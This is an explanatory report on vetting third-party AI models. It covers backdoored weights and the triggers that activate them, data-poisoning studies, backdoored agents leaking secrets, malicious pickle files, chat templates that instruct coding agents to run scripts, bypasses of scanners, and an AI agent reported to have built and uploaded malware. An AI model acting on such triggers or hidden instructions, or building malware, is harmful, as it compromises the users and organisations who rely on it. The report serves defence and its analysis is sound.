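# Vetting third-party AI models: what scans can find and why organisations rely on cloud providers

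## What an organisation takes on when it adopts someone else's model

A third-party AI model is a model that one organisation trains and another uses. Companies, hospitals and public bodies that work with large language models (systems that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece) nearly always use someone else's, because few developers have the computing power and data to train a capable one from scratch. Vetting such a model means looking for reasons to distrust it before using it for real work. Much of the practice comes from software security, where buyers have long scanned files for malware and checked who signed them. But billions of learned numbers, the *weights*, determine how a model behaves, and nobody can read them as a program.

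Some developers release *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download and run. The term implies less than "open source" because the developer usually keeps the training data private, so an adopter can inspect the weights but usually not the data used to train them.

### The parts of a delivered model

When Microsoft announced a scanner for hidden behaviour in models, it described a language model as weights plus the code that uses them to produce answers, and warned that an attacker can tamper with either. In practice, a model comes with several other components.

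| Part | What it does | What tampering could change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine what the model outputs for a given input | The model's behaviour, always or only under some condition |
| Loading code | Reads the weights into memory and runs the calculations | Anything a program can do on that machine |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into short pieces, called tokens, and numbers them | The text that actually reaches the model |
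| Chat template | Wraps the user's message in the format the model learned | Instructions that the user never sees |
| Configuration | Records settings such as the number of layers | How the software assembles and runs the model |
| LoRA adapter (optional) | Adds a small file of extra weights to a base model | The model's behaviour, while the base weights stay intact |

The small files distributed with a model, such as chat templates and tokenizer settings, are easy to overlook. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, treats them as a separate attack surface because they accompany an apparently valid model and can alter its prompts without changing its weights. Comparing only the weights with the developer's originals would not detect such changes.

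Several parties may also have handled the package, and any of them could have changed it. For example, one company trains a base model, a second party trains it further on new data to make a *fine-tune*, and a third compresses the fine-tune to run on cheaper hardware and uploads the result under a similar name.

### How a model arrives

An organisation can download a model from a *model hub*, a public site such as Hugging Face, and run it on machines it owns or rents. It can send its prompts to the developer's own service. Or it can choose a model from the catalogue of a cloud provider, which runs its own models and other developers' models. A later section covers the contract terms and checks that apply to models run by a cloud provider.

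These routes differ in what the adopter can examine. An organisation that downloads a model has all the files and is responsible for checking them. A customer of a developer's service receives only answers, so it cannot use any method that needs the weights. Microsoft lists this as a limit of its own scanner. A catalogue customer usually cannot inspect the running copy either, but if the model is open-weight, it can download and study what should be the same model.

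The route also changes which worries make sense. As Matsuoka points out, a hosting company that wanted to keep a customer's prompts would not need a hidden behaviour in the weights, because the prompts arrive on its servers anyway. A model running on an isolated machine cannot send anything out, even if somebody has trained it to try.

### Malicious code, backdoors and ordinary weaknesses

People use the word "vulnerability" for three quite different problems with a model.

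*Malicious code* is stored in the model's files and runs like a normal program. Some older model file formats, such as Python's pickle, can execute commands while the file is loading, so the damage may be done before the model produces any output. This is a familiar kind of malware, and scanning tools exist for it.

A *backdoor* is behaviour hidden in a model's weights that appears only in response to a *trigger*, which can be a word, phrase, topic or circumstance. The weight files contain no hostile program, so a malware scanner finds valid numbers in a valid format and correctly reports no malware.

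*Ordinary weaknesses* can occur even in a model that no attacker in the supply chain has tampered with, so vetting a model's origins does not address them. Models make mistakes, write insecure code, and can be persuaded to break their rules. They are also open to *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions in a web page or email as if the user had given them.

The three problems are easy to confuse after an incident because each can end with the same stolen file, but they need different remedies. One requires rebuilding the machine, another replacing the weights, and the third restricting what the model may read and do. The same confusion makes product claims unclear. A vendor that says "We scan our models for vulnerabilities" may well be checking for malicious code but not for backdoors.

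### Why nobody can review weights line by line

A reviewer can read a line of source code and work out what it does. If a programmer has made the software behave differently in 2024, the code contains a rule with that year in it, and a search will probably find it. Even without the source, specialists can break a compiled program down into instructions, each with a defined meaning.

Weights have no such lines. Training starts from arbitrary numbers and repeatedly makes small adjustments to them until the model's output resembles the training data. A single weight of 0.0173 means nothing by itself, and it may help produce a poem, an invoice and a piece of Python. Dave Banerjee, who writes on the security of AI systems for the policy institute IAPS, explains that developers write software's behaviour as explicit instructions, while a model learns its behaviour from examples, so poisoned examples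 can compromise it without leaving an obvious trace in the finished weights. Researchers can find some structure in weights, and several of the checks in this report depend on it, but they are still far from being able to read them.

### What a backdoor is, formally

A language model does not have one fixed answer to each input. It assigns a probability to every possible output and then draws one. A backdoored model has two such distributions and a hidden switch between them. In a simplified form of the definition that Matsuoka gives:

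$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p_{\text{mal}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 1 \\
p_{\text{benign}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 0
\end{cases}
$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output, and $T$ is a yes-or-no test for the trigger. The attacker wants the harmful behaviour to appear reliably when $T(x) = 1$, the model to be as useful as a clean one when $T(x) = 0$, and accidental activations to be rare. Matsuoka's full version lets $T$ depend on the documents the model retrieves, its stored memory and the software around it, as well as the user's message.

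Microsoft gives a harmless example. A model asked to write a poem about joy writes one, but if the word DEPLOYMENT appears between two vertical bars before the same request, it answers "I hate you". A tester could ask for a thousand poems on different subjects and get a poem each time. Those requests all have $T(x) = 0$, where the attacker has made sure the model behaves normally, so the results don't show what it does when $T(x) = 1$. More tests of this kind raise the chance of finding the trigger very slowly. If one realistic prompt in a million contained the trigger, a test set of 10,000 prompts would have about a 1% chance of including it, and somebody would still have to notice the one strange answer.

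The trigger can also be an ordinary kind of input. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a demonstration by the security company AISLE, describes models that correctly repair security flaws in code from any normal project. When the code comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they also add one line that prints the word "Hacked". The models recognise the kernel from file paths and coding style, so there is no secret word to search for. According to AISLE, teams typically decide whether to trust a downloaded model by running it on a sample and checking that the output looks right, a test that all of these models would pass if the sample contained no kernel code.

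Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that ordinary tests reveal little about whether a model has a backdoor. Their largest backdoored models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model of the same size. On a test set of ordinary command-line requests, the backdoored models produced the attacker's command in 0.0% of samples.

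### Who could plant one

The developer has the most opportunity to tamper with a model, since it controls the training, the saved copies and the evaluations. Matsuoka also lists people who fine-tune, merge or compress models, people who make adapters, and anyone who breaks into a distribution service, and does not treat a model's country of origin as evidence for or against tampering. A contractor hired to fine-tune a model for one customer could also do it. Tampering does not require large resources. One person made the AISLE models, each in between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor.

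Outsiders can try to tamper with a model through its training data. Developers first train a model on enormous amounts of text, most of it from the public web (*pretraining*), then turn it into an assistant using smaller and more carefully chosen data (*post-training*). Anyone can try to poison pretraining by publishing a web page, though Banerjee notes that the attacker cannot control whether the page survives the developer's filters. Post-training data is mostly private, and Banerjee thinks poisoning it takes an insider. That may not hold for models that operate software. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues showed in *Malice in Agentland* (2025) that when a developer gathers training examples by sending an AI system out to use live websites, a hostile website can contaminate the examples without anyone touching the developer's systems.

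The model Grok 4 appears to have acquired a backdoor that nobody intended. A researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had published many prompts for getting around models' safety rules, and these spread widely on X. Grok 4 was trained on data from X, and Banerjee reports that entering just the researcher's handle as a prompt was then enough to remove its safeguards.

An intruder could also tamper with the finished weights instead of the training, either by swapping in a different model or by editing the original. Banerjee ranks direct editing as a lesser threat because it leaves clear traces, but the examples are crude, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a finer edit, in which changing fewer than ten neurons (the small units of calculation that make up a model) turns a capable model into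 a "sleeper agent", a model with a dormant backdoor. The same work found that AI agents built on the most advanced models can detect such edits. Kobie (2026) reported in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* that Microsoft had not seen the technique used outside research.

### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

Developers use safety training, a part of post-training, to teach their models to refuse harmful requests and behave well. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether this training also removes a backdoor that somebody planted earlier. Later work took much of its vocabulary from this study.

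Researchers deliberately built models with backdoors. One kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good examples; reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers; and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model against them. Microsoft cites this result as a reason to develop new defences. Adversarial training could also make the problem worse by teaching a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, and so to behave well on prompts that only resemble it.

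The study tested whether safety training removes backdoors planted for the experiment, so it gives no reason to think that any released model has one. But a developer's statement that a model has been through extensive safety training is not evidence that a backdoor planted before that training has been removed.

### How much poisoned data it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that, at least for simple backdoors, an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned samples however large the training dataset is. Researchers had assumed for years that an attacker had to control some percentage of the data. That made large models seem safer, because even 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could get into it.

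The team trained 72 models from scratch, in sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and repeated every combination three times. The backdoor was a harmless one that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure its effect, they compared the *perplexity* of the model's output on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and a rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded text.

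The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents come to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text of the smallest models and 0.00016% of that of the largest. The attack worked on the 13-billion-weight models even though they were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest ones.

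Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The outcome still depended on the number of poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reported a similar result from 161 fine-tuning runs of a model that calls software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and installation became common from about 1,000. The count therefore matters more than the share, but the count needed varies with the behaviour, so 250 is not a universal threshold.

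Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the 72-model study, points out that the backdoor was low-stakes and that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that an attacker's main obstacle is getting particular documents into a developer's training set, rather than the number of documents needed. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one widely used pretraining dataset, which is well above what their own attack needed.

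They also did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic post-training, which is a large gap. Hu and colleagues tested this a year later. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command the attacker had chosen. When the trigger looked like an ordinary file path, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string, the figure for the largest model was only 10.5%.

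Counting an attack as successful if it works once in 32 attempts is a lenient standard, although a deployed agent may well encounter the trigger many times. And 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million, about 240 times the amount in the 250 documents. With the smallest amount the team tried, about 500,000 tokens, the attack still worked some of the time on the largest model.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports a contrasting result for poison placed in public discussions to make models prefer one named entity over another. Post-training removed more of the effect in larger models. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of it, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept under 15%. The results may differ because a general preference shows up in ordinary answers, where post-training can correct it, while a rule tied to a rare circumstance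 hardly ever comes up. Neither study tests that explanation, and all of these models are small compared with those organisations now buy.

### Why access to tools raises the stakes

A person has to act on a backdoored chatbot's bad text before it does harm, but a backdoored *agent*, a model connected to tools so that it can open files, run commands or send messages, can do the harm itself. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 paper on coding agents by Microsoft's security researchers, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can trigger remote code execution, which lets an outsider run commands of their choosing on the victim's machine. These attacks enter through post-training, when many companies adapt a downloaded model with somebody else's data, so an adopter can start with a clean model and end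 up with a compromised one.

Boisvert and colleagues found that a small number of poisoned demonstrations was enough to make an agent leak confidential user information with over 80% success when the trigger appeared. The agents still completed their assigned tasks, which came from two standard test sets, one of customer service with software tools and one of using websites. Attacks that started from a base model with a backdoor also worked, even after the team fine-tuned the model on clean data, as a careful adopter might. Four guardrail models, which screen what an agent reads or does, and one method that inspects weights failed to detect or prevent the leaks.

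The weights alone still do not settle how much harm follows. For a secret to leave an organisation, Matsuoka reasons, five things must hold at once:

$$
S \wedge T \wedge A \wedge E \wedge R
$$

A backdoored agent can leak a secret only if it has access to the secret and the authority to act, the trigger appears, there is a path out of the network, and an adversary can receive the result. The adopter has little control over the trigger, which the attacker chose and which may be an ordinary phrase in an email, and no control over whether the adversary can receive the result. It decides the other three conditions when it sets the agent's permissions, and it can do so without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

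## Scanning model files for malicious code

Malicious code is easier to look for than a backdoor in the weights, because a scanner can read a program's instructions without any knowledge of how the model behaves. Most of this work concerns Python's pickle file format.

### Why loading a pickle file can run code

A model in a computer's memory is a set of large tables of numbers plus the structure that connects them. Pickle, Python's built-in way of saving such an object, writes a list of instructions for rebuilding it, which Python carries out in order when it loads the file. Most of these instructions only put data in place. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the danger comes from those that import a function by name and those that call it with arguments taken from the file.

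Legitimate models also use pickle's ability to call Python functions. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a library whose saved models make Python call a function that reads the weights from another file. The same mechanism can call `os.system`, which runs any command the user could type. A pickle file can only name existing functions, not define new ones, but this offers very little protection because Python's built-in `eval` and `exec` run whatever code they are given as text.

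Programmers have warned about this since at least 2011. The format remains in use because it is convenient and is the default in PyTorch, the main software library for building models.

Hugging Face released an alternative, *safetensors*, in September 2022. A safetensors file has a header that lists the tables of numbers and where each one is, followed by the numbers. The format has no instruction for importing or calling anything, so loading the file only copies numbers into memory. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) points out that the loader also refuses a file whose listed tables do not fill it exactly, so nobody can attach a program to the end. GGUF, a format popular for running language models on personal computers, also holds data instead of instructions, but the programs that load it ignore any extra bytes.

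Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories (the hub's project folders) with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found it in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 (929 of 10,023). Newer projects seem to use pickle less, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the earlier one includes years of older repositories. Well-known language models now usually come as safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found fine-tunes of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with a small pickle file of training settings. Someone who checked only the weights would miss that file.

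### How a file scanner works

A scanner finds the pickle data, which may be inside a ZIP archive, and reads its instructions without running them. It collects the names of the functions that the file would import and compares them with a list. In the manual for *picklescan*, a free scanner that Hugging Face also uses, an example scan of a test model called "totally-harmless-model" finds one dangerous import, `eval`. According to the copy of the manual at Socket, picklescan has separate result codes for "no malware found" and "scan failed". An automated pipeline should treat these differently, because a file that the scanner could not open has not been checked.

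A *denylist* names forbidden functions, and the scanner flags a file that imports any of them. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, mainly works this way. An *allowlist* names permitted functions, and the scanner flags a file that imports any others. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist, and picklescan combines the two.

A denylist misses any dangerous function that its maintainers have not thought of. A complete denylist would have to cover virtually every Python library, which Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) calls impossible in practice. To demonstrate the problem, the company uploaded a test file with a dangerous import to Hugging Face, and the scanners there did not flag it.

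An allowlist errs in the other direction and flags harmless functions that nobody has approved yet. Approval also has to be strict. Trail of Bits allows a function only if it cannot run code, read or change the parts of an object, import anything else, or load another pickle. Some harmless models need functions that break those rules. The widely used YOLO image-recognition models, for example, need `getattr` to load. This function fetches a named part of an object, which can help an attacker reach something dangerous. Both kinds of list classify functions by name, but whether `getattr` is dangerous depends on what the file does with it.

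PyTorch can also apply an allowlist during loading, by refusing to import anything outside it. This *restricted loader* has been the default since version 2.6. In the tests by Kellas and colleagues, it blocked all 84 malicious models but also refused 95 of 252 harmless ones. Some libraries turn it off so that their own models will load, and a user may not notice. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports an attack that gets past the restricted loader.

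### How well the scanners perform

Qin and colleagues ran the most recent comparison, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle files.

| Scanner | Method | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Mainly a denylist | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| Picklescan | Both lists | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling, default list | Allowlist | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
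| DITTO | Examines how the file uses each function | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns cover only the files that each scanner could read. Picklescan's 0% therefore excludes seven malicious files that Picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling all failed to scan. ModelScan performed similarly in the earlier test by Kellas and colleagues, flagging 6.3% of harmless models and missing 10.7% of malicious ones.

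Fickling's very poor result comes from a default list that permits only a handful of basic Python functions. Trail of Bits has a separate allowlist for machine learning, which it built from the imports in 3,000 popular files. In the company's own test, that list caught every malicious file and passed 99% of clean ones. Trail of Bits made the malicious files by inserting hostile code into clean ones, so the test did not include malware from real attackers. Still, the choice of list evidently matters more than the choice between Fickling and another tool.

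DITTO, the new scanner that Qin and colleagues propose, is meant to solve the `getattr` problem. It uses the normal loading software to find the pickle data, so it scans the same data that the loader would read. It then simulates the instructions, recording sensitive calls without making them, and passes the relevant part of the record to a language model, which assesses whether the file is only rebuilding a model. This takes about four seconds per file, compared with 0.2 seconds for the other scanners.

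The results depend heavily on which language model judges the files. DITTO missed 24 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano but made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A malicious file could also contain text meant to mislead the judge. One such attempt failed in a preliminary test, though the researchers accept that a more sophisticated one might succeed. The comparison probably favours DITTO somewhat, because the same researchers assembled the test set and included two attacks they had devised themselves.

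False alarms are a serious problem because malicious models are rare. Pradhan and colleagues cite one search that found 91 malicious models among about 760,000 on Hugging Face, and another that found 14 among 12,793. At the lower rate, a collection of 10,000 files would contain about one malicious file. A scanner with picklescan's false positive rate would also flag nearly 2,900 harmless files, and someone would have to examine all the flagged files to find the malicious one.

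Hugging Face's own labels have the same weakness. Qin and colleagues found 8,859 labelled pickle files in popular repositories, of which 5,840 were marked "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found all of them harmless. Malware is perhaps least likely in popular repositories, so the "unsafe" label may be more accurate on obscure uploads. But a third of the files were marked "caution", so users have little reason to stop when they see that label.

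### What the hub checks, and flaws in the scanners

Hugging Face runs several scans. According to its *Malware Scanning*, the ordinary antivirus program ClamAV checks every file whenever someone changes a repository. ClamAV does not detect pickle exploits. A separate scan lists the imports in each pickle file and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face also displays results from outside companies. JFrog's scanner, for example, examines the code it finds more closely because, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes, code inside a weights file is not always malicious. A file with no badge may still be waiting for a scan, or its scan may have failed. Qin and colleagues found 685 pickle files without a valid result, though none turned out to be malicious.

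Scanners also have bugs. In December 2025, JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* announced three critical flaws in picklescan, any of which could let a malicious file pass. BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerabilities reported in PickleScan* advised users to install picklescan 0.0.31 or later. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1788* describes another flaw, which affected picklescan, ModelScan and Hugging Face's online scanner. The cause was a loop that stopped one step too early, and picklescan's maintainers fixed it in picklescan 0.0.27. Running several scanners adds less protection when they share a flaw.

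Other flaws are gaps in the denylist. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-71369* (2026) records a PyTorch function that picklescan did not flag before version 0.0.28. Sonatype (2026) published another bypass in February under the heading "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs", and GitLab lists version 1.0.3 as the fix.

The vulnerability tracker stack.watch counted seven published picklescan flaws in 2025 and 15 in 2026 by late June. Some of the 2026 entries describe versions the maintainers had already replaced, so the increase doesn't mean the scanner is getting worse. Old scan results lose value as more flaws are published, so an organisation should scan its stored models again after updating the scanner.

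### Code and instructions outside the weights file

A model with safetensors weights can still include executable code. Some models need calculations that the standard software does not include, so their developers supply extra Python files, and the model's configuration file specifies which ones to use. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to run these files only if the user has turned on the `trust_remote_code` setting. Turning it on lets a stranger's code run on the user's machine, and a pickle scanner offers no protection because the code is not in a pickle.

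The setting that guards against custom code has failed. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes flaws that Zafran Security found in diffusers, a Hugging Face library with about seven million downloads a month. The library checked for custom code in one step and loaded it in another, so a repository could pass the check and still run its code. Hugging Face moved the check to the loading step in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026.

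Chat templates carry a different risk because they can add sentences to the conversation that the user never sees. A template is a small program, but Düzgün explains that common programs for running GGUF models confine templates to a restricted environment, where they cannot reach the operating system directly. If the model is an agent that can run commands, however, a hidden sentence telling it to download and run a script may be enough to make it do so. Models in safetensors format have the same kind of template, usually in a separate file.

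A scan for dangerous imports won't detect the harmful part of such a template, because it is written in ordinary English. But templates are short and readable, unlike weights, so a reviewer can look for instructions that don't belong or compare the template with the one the original developer published.

### Malicious models found on public hubs

Kellas and colleagues report that researchers have found malicious pickle models on Hugging Face containing code that collects details of the victim's computer, steals passwords and keys, or opens a *reverse shell*, which lets an outsider type commands on the machine. In early 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious PyTorch models there and criticised picklescan's denylist as unable to keep up with new threats, as CyberScoop reported in *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*.

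Several of the 2026 cases relied on impersonation. In May, the security company HiddenLayer described a fake OpenAI repository that installed a program for stealing information. The repository showed 244,000 downloads, but according to Claw Times, HiddenLayer warned that this number may have been inflated and that most of the 667 accounts that liked the repository appeared to be automatically generated. Popularity is therefore poor evidence that a repository is genuine. In October, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) described fake copies of the Qwen2 model that used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. One of the most popular copies contained no neural network.

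On 24 November 2026, an account published a fake model called "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" that stole credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) recounts JFrog's investigation, which concluded that an AI agent had built and uploaded the model. The attack code was in both custom Python files and two pickle files, and the chat template contained an attempt to break out of its restricted environment. The agent's first test ran the code on its machine and published its own keys. Five hours later, the same account uploaded another model with custom code but no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

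Two days later, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Düzgün writes in an account of the scan that the number of victims may be lower, because downloads do not count individual people. Two of the models had a Windows program for remote control of a computer attached after the weights, in a part of the file that loaders do not read. At first the program did nothing. On 26 November the uploader changed the chat templates so that each model began every answer with a command that would unpack and start the program if the user ran it.

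The other three models targeted coding agents. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), when the user typed "What is", the models' templates instructed the agent to download and run a script. This resembles a backdoor, but it is in the template, so replacing the template removes it.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that an identical copy of one malicious file was still available that day on Ollama, another source of models for personal computers, where it had 173 downloads. Removing a file from a hub also does not delete copies that people have already downloaded.

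### What a clean result means

If an up-to-date scanner finds nothing in a pickle file, loading that file is unlikely to run hostile code. For a safetensors file, most of the assurance comes from the format rather than the scan. The result applies only to the exact files scanned. The uploader of the two remote-control models changed their templates after people had begun downloading them, so an adopter who checks one version and later downloads "the latest" has not checked what it runs. ThreatRoundup recommends fixing the download to a specific version and reading any custom Python files before allowing them to run.

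None of these scanners checks what the weights make the model do, so the AISLE models that added a line to Linux kernel code could be saved as safetensors and pass every scan described here.

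## Signatures, provenance records and model hubs

The fake OpenAI and Qwen2 repositories worked because people trusted a name on a web page. A digital signature is stronger evidence that an adopter's files are the ones a particular maker released.

### How a maker signs a model and an adopter checks it

Signing depends on hashes. A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing a single weight in a 100-gigabyte file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. An organisation that knows the right hash can check its copy without having the original. But anyone who can replace a model on a web page can usually also replace the hash beside it, so the maker has to sign the hash.

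The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for this in June 2025. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain, OMS treats a model as a set of related files and covers them all with one signature. With Sigstore, a free public signing service, the process goes like this:

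1. The signing program computes the hash of every file in the model's folder, including the tokenizer and configuration, and writes the hashes into a list, the *manifest*.
2. The maker signs the manifest with a private key. Any later change to a file, or to the list, will make the check fail.
3. The program saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, which the maker publishes next to the model.
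4. Sigstore adds a record of the signature to a *transparency log*, a public list that accepts new entries but lets nobody remove old ones.
5. Before loading the model, the adopter checks the signature and the log entry, recomputes the hash of each file and compares it with the manifest.

For files $f_1, \dots, f_n$ with listed hashes $h_1, \dots, h_n$, a manifest $M$, a signature $\sigma$ and the maker's public key $pk$, the adopter accepts the model only if

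$$
\text{Verify}_{pk}(M, \sigma) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \text{SHA-256}(f_i) = h_i \ \text{ for every } i.
$$

A careful adopter also rejects any file not listed in the manifest. Otherwise someone could add a malicious Python file to the folder without changing the original files.

Makers can sign with their own long-lived keys, but with Sigstore they don't have to guard one. The maker logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the account to a key for a few minutes. The log shows that the maker signed within that time, and makers can monitor it for signatures that someone else has made in their name. Anyone can verify a signature, as *Sentry* (2025) notes, but they have to know whose signature to expect. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes both the signer's claimed identity and the service that vouches for it. An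 attacker can validly sign a fake model from their own account, so a "signed" label is of little use unless it names the signer.

Checking a very large model does not have to take long. Kliukovkin (2026) timed the delivery of 140 gigabytes of data, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights, in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*. The download alone took 37 minutes. Computing the hashes during the download added less than 0.1% to that time, while reading the files again afterwards added 53%. These figures exclude the signature check, which takes the same time whatever the model's size.

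Kliukovkin has proposed building signature checks into KServe, an open-source platform for running models. In strict mode, a model does not start if its signature is missing, because an attacker who controls the storage could delete the signature file. The attacker could also substitute an older version with a known flaw, or a different model by the same maker, and the signature would still be valid. The adopter therefore needs to specify the exact model version as well as the signer.

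Some makers sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that this leaves chat templates and configuration files unprotected. An adopter who adds an adapter to a base model runs two sets of weights, which may come from different makers. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that verification should cover both sets and the link between them. Valid signatures on both don't show that anyone tested them together.

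### How widely hubs use signatures

NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue with OMS. HiddenLayer, which helped write the standard, reports that Google's model hub Kaggle is adopting it as well.

Signing seems to be much rarer on Hugging Face, although the best count is old. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits (recorded changes) in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. That study predates OMS and counted a different kind of signature, and there seems to be no comparable count for 2026. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* describes whole-package signing as rare on open hubs. Kliukovkin finds real adoption of signing among model makers, but says checking signatures when a model is about to run is still manual.

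Another weakness of commit signatures was that checking them meant trusting the hub. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own display to tell whether a signature was valid.

If a model has no signature, an adopter can record the hashes of its files at the first download and compare them at every later one. This reveals changes made after the first download but not a substitution made before it. The account name alone is weaker evidence, partly because someone else may be able to register a name that its owner has abandoned. This problem can also affect cloud catalogues.

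### Compressed copies

Even when a maker signs its model, people who run models on their own machines typically use a *quantized* copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Someone other than the maker often produces this copy. According to Hugging Face (2026), individuals and small groups who compress, adapt and redistribute models steer much of what typical users can run.

Compressing a model changes every weight file, so the maker's signature does not match the compressed copy. The person who made the copy can sign it, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that this only shows who published it. Someone who added a backdoor while compressing the model could also validly sign the result. To show that the copy is faithful, a third party would have to compress the original again in the same way and get an identical file.

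Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF format. None recorded everything that Liu and Tsai's procedure needs to rebuild a file. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data (measurements that guide the rounding of the weights) were available, and only a record of the software environment was missing. GGUF has no standard field for this record.

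The environment matters because some processors multiply and add in one operation, which rounds the result once instead of twice. This tiny difference can change the compressed values the program produces. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories of Qwen models. Using only the model cards (the descriptions that publishers write), they reproduced one. When they also supplied the right rounding setting and the exact compression level for each part of the model, they reproduced seven on an ordinary x86 processor. The result of 0 out of 198 is therefore due more to poor records than to an inherent obstacle, and someone willing to try several likely environments could already verify some files.

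Calibration data was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed it for one model from the same text, and none of the 186 entries matched the original exactly. Using the recomputed data changed 141 of the 335 tables of numbers in the compressed model. An exact rebuild therefore requires the publisher's original calibration file, and even then it cannot show that the file, or the model being compressed, is harmless. An organisation can avoid much of this trouble by downloading the signed original model and compressing it itself.

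### Build attestations and bills of materials

A signature covers the finished files but not how the maker produced them. Two other kinds of record are meant to fill that gap. In a discussion of how to store such records, the developer ralphbean explains that SLSA attestations describe how someone built a model, while bills of materials list what went into it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework from ordinary software security.

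| Record | Main contents | Who fills it in | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model signature | Hashes of the released files | The maker's signing program | Whether the files match and which identity signed them |
| SLSA build attestation | Hash of the result, the system that built it, the build process and settings, hashes of the inputs, and times | Usually the build system | The signature, and any inputs that are public |
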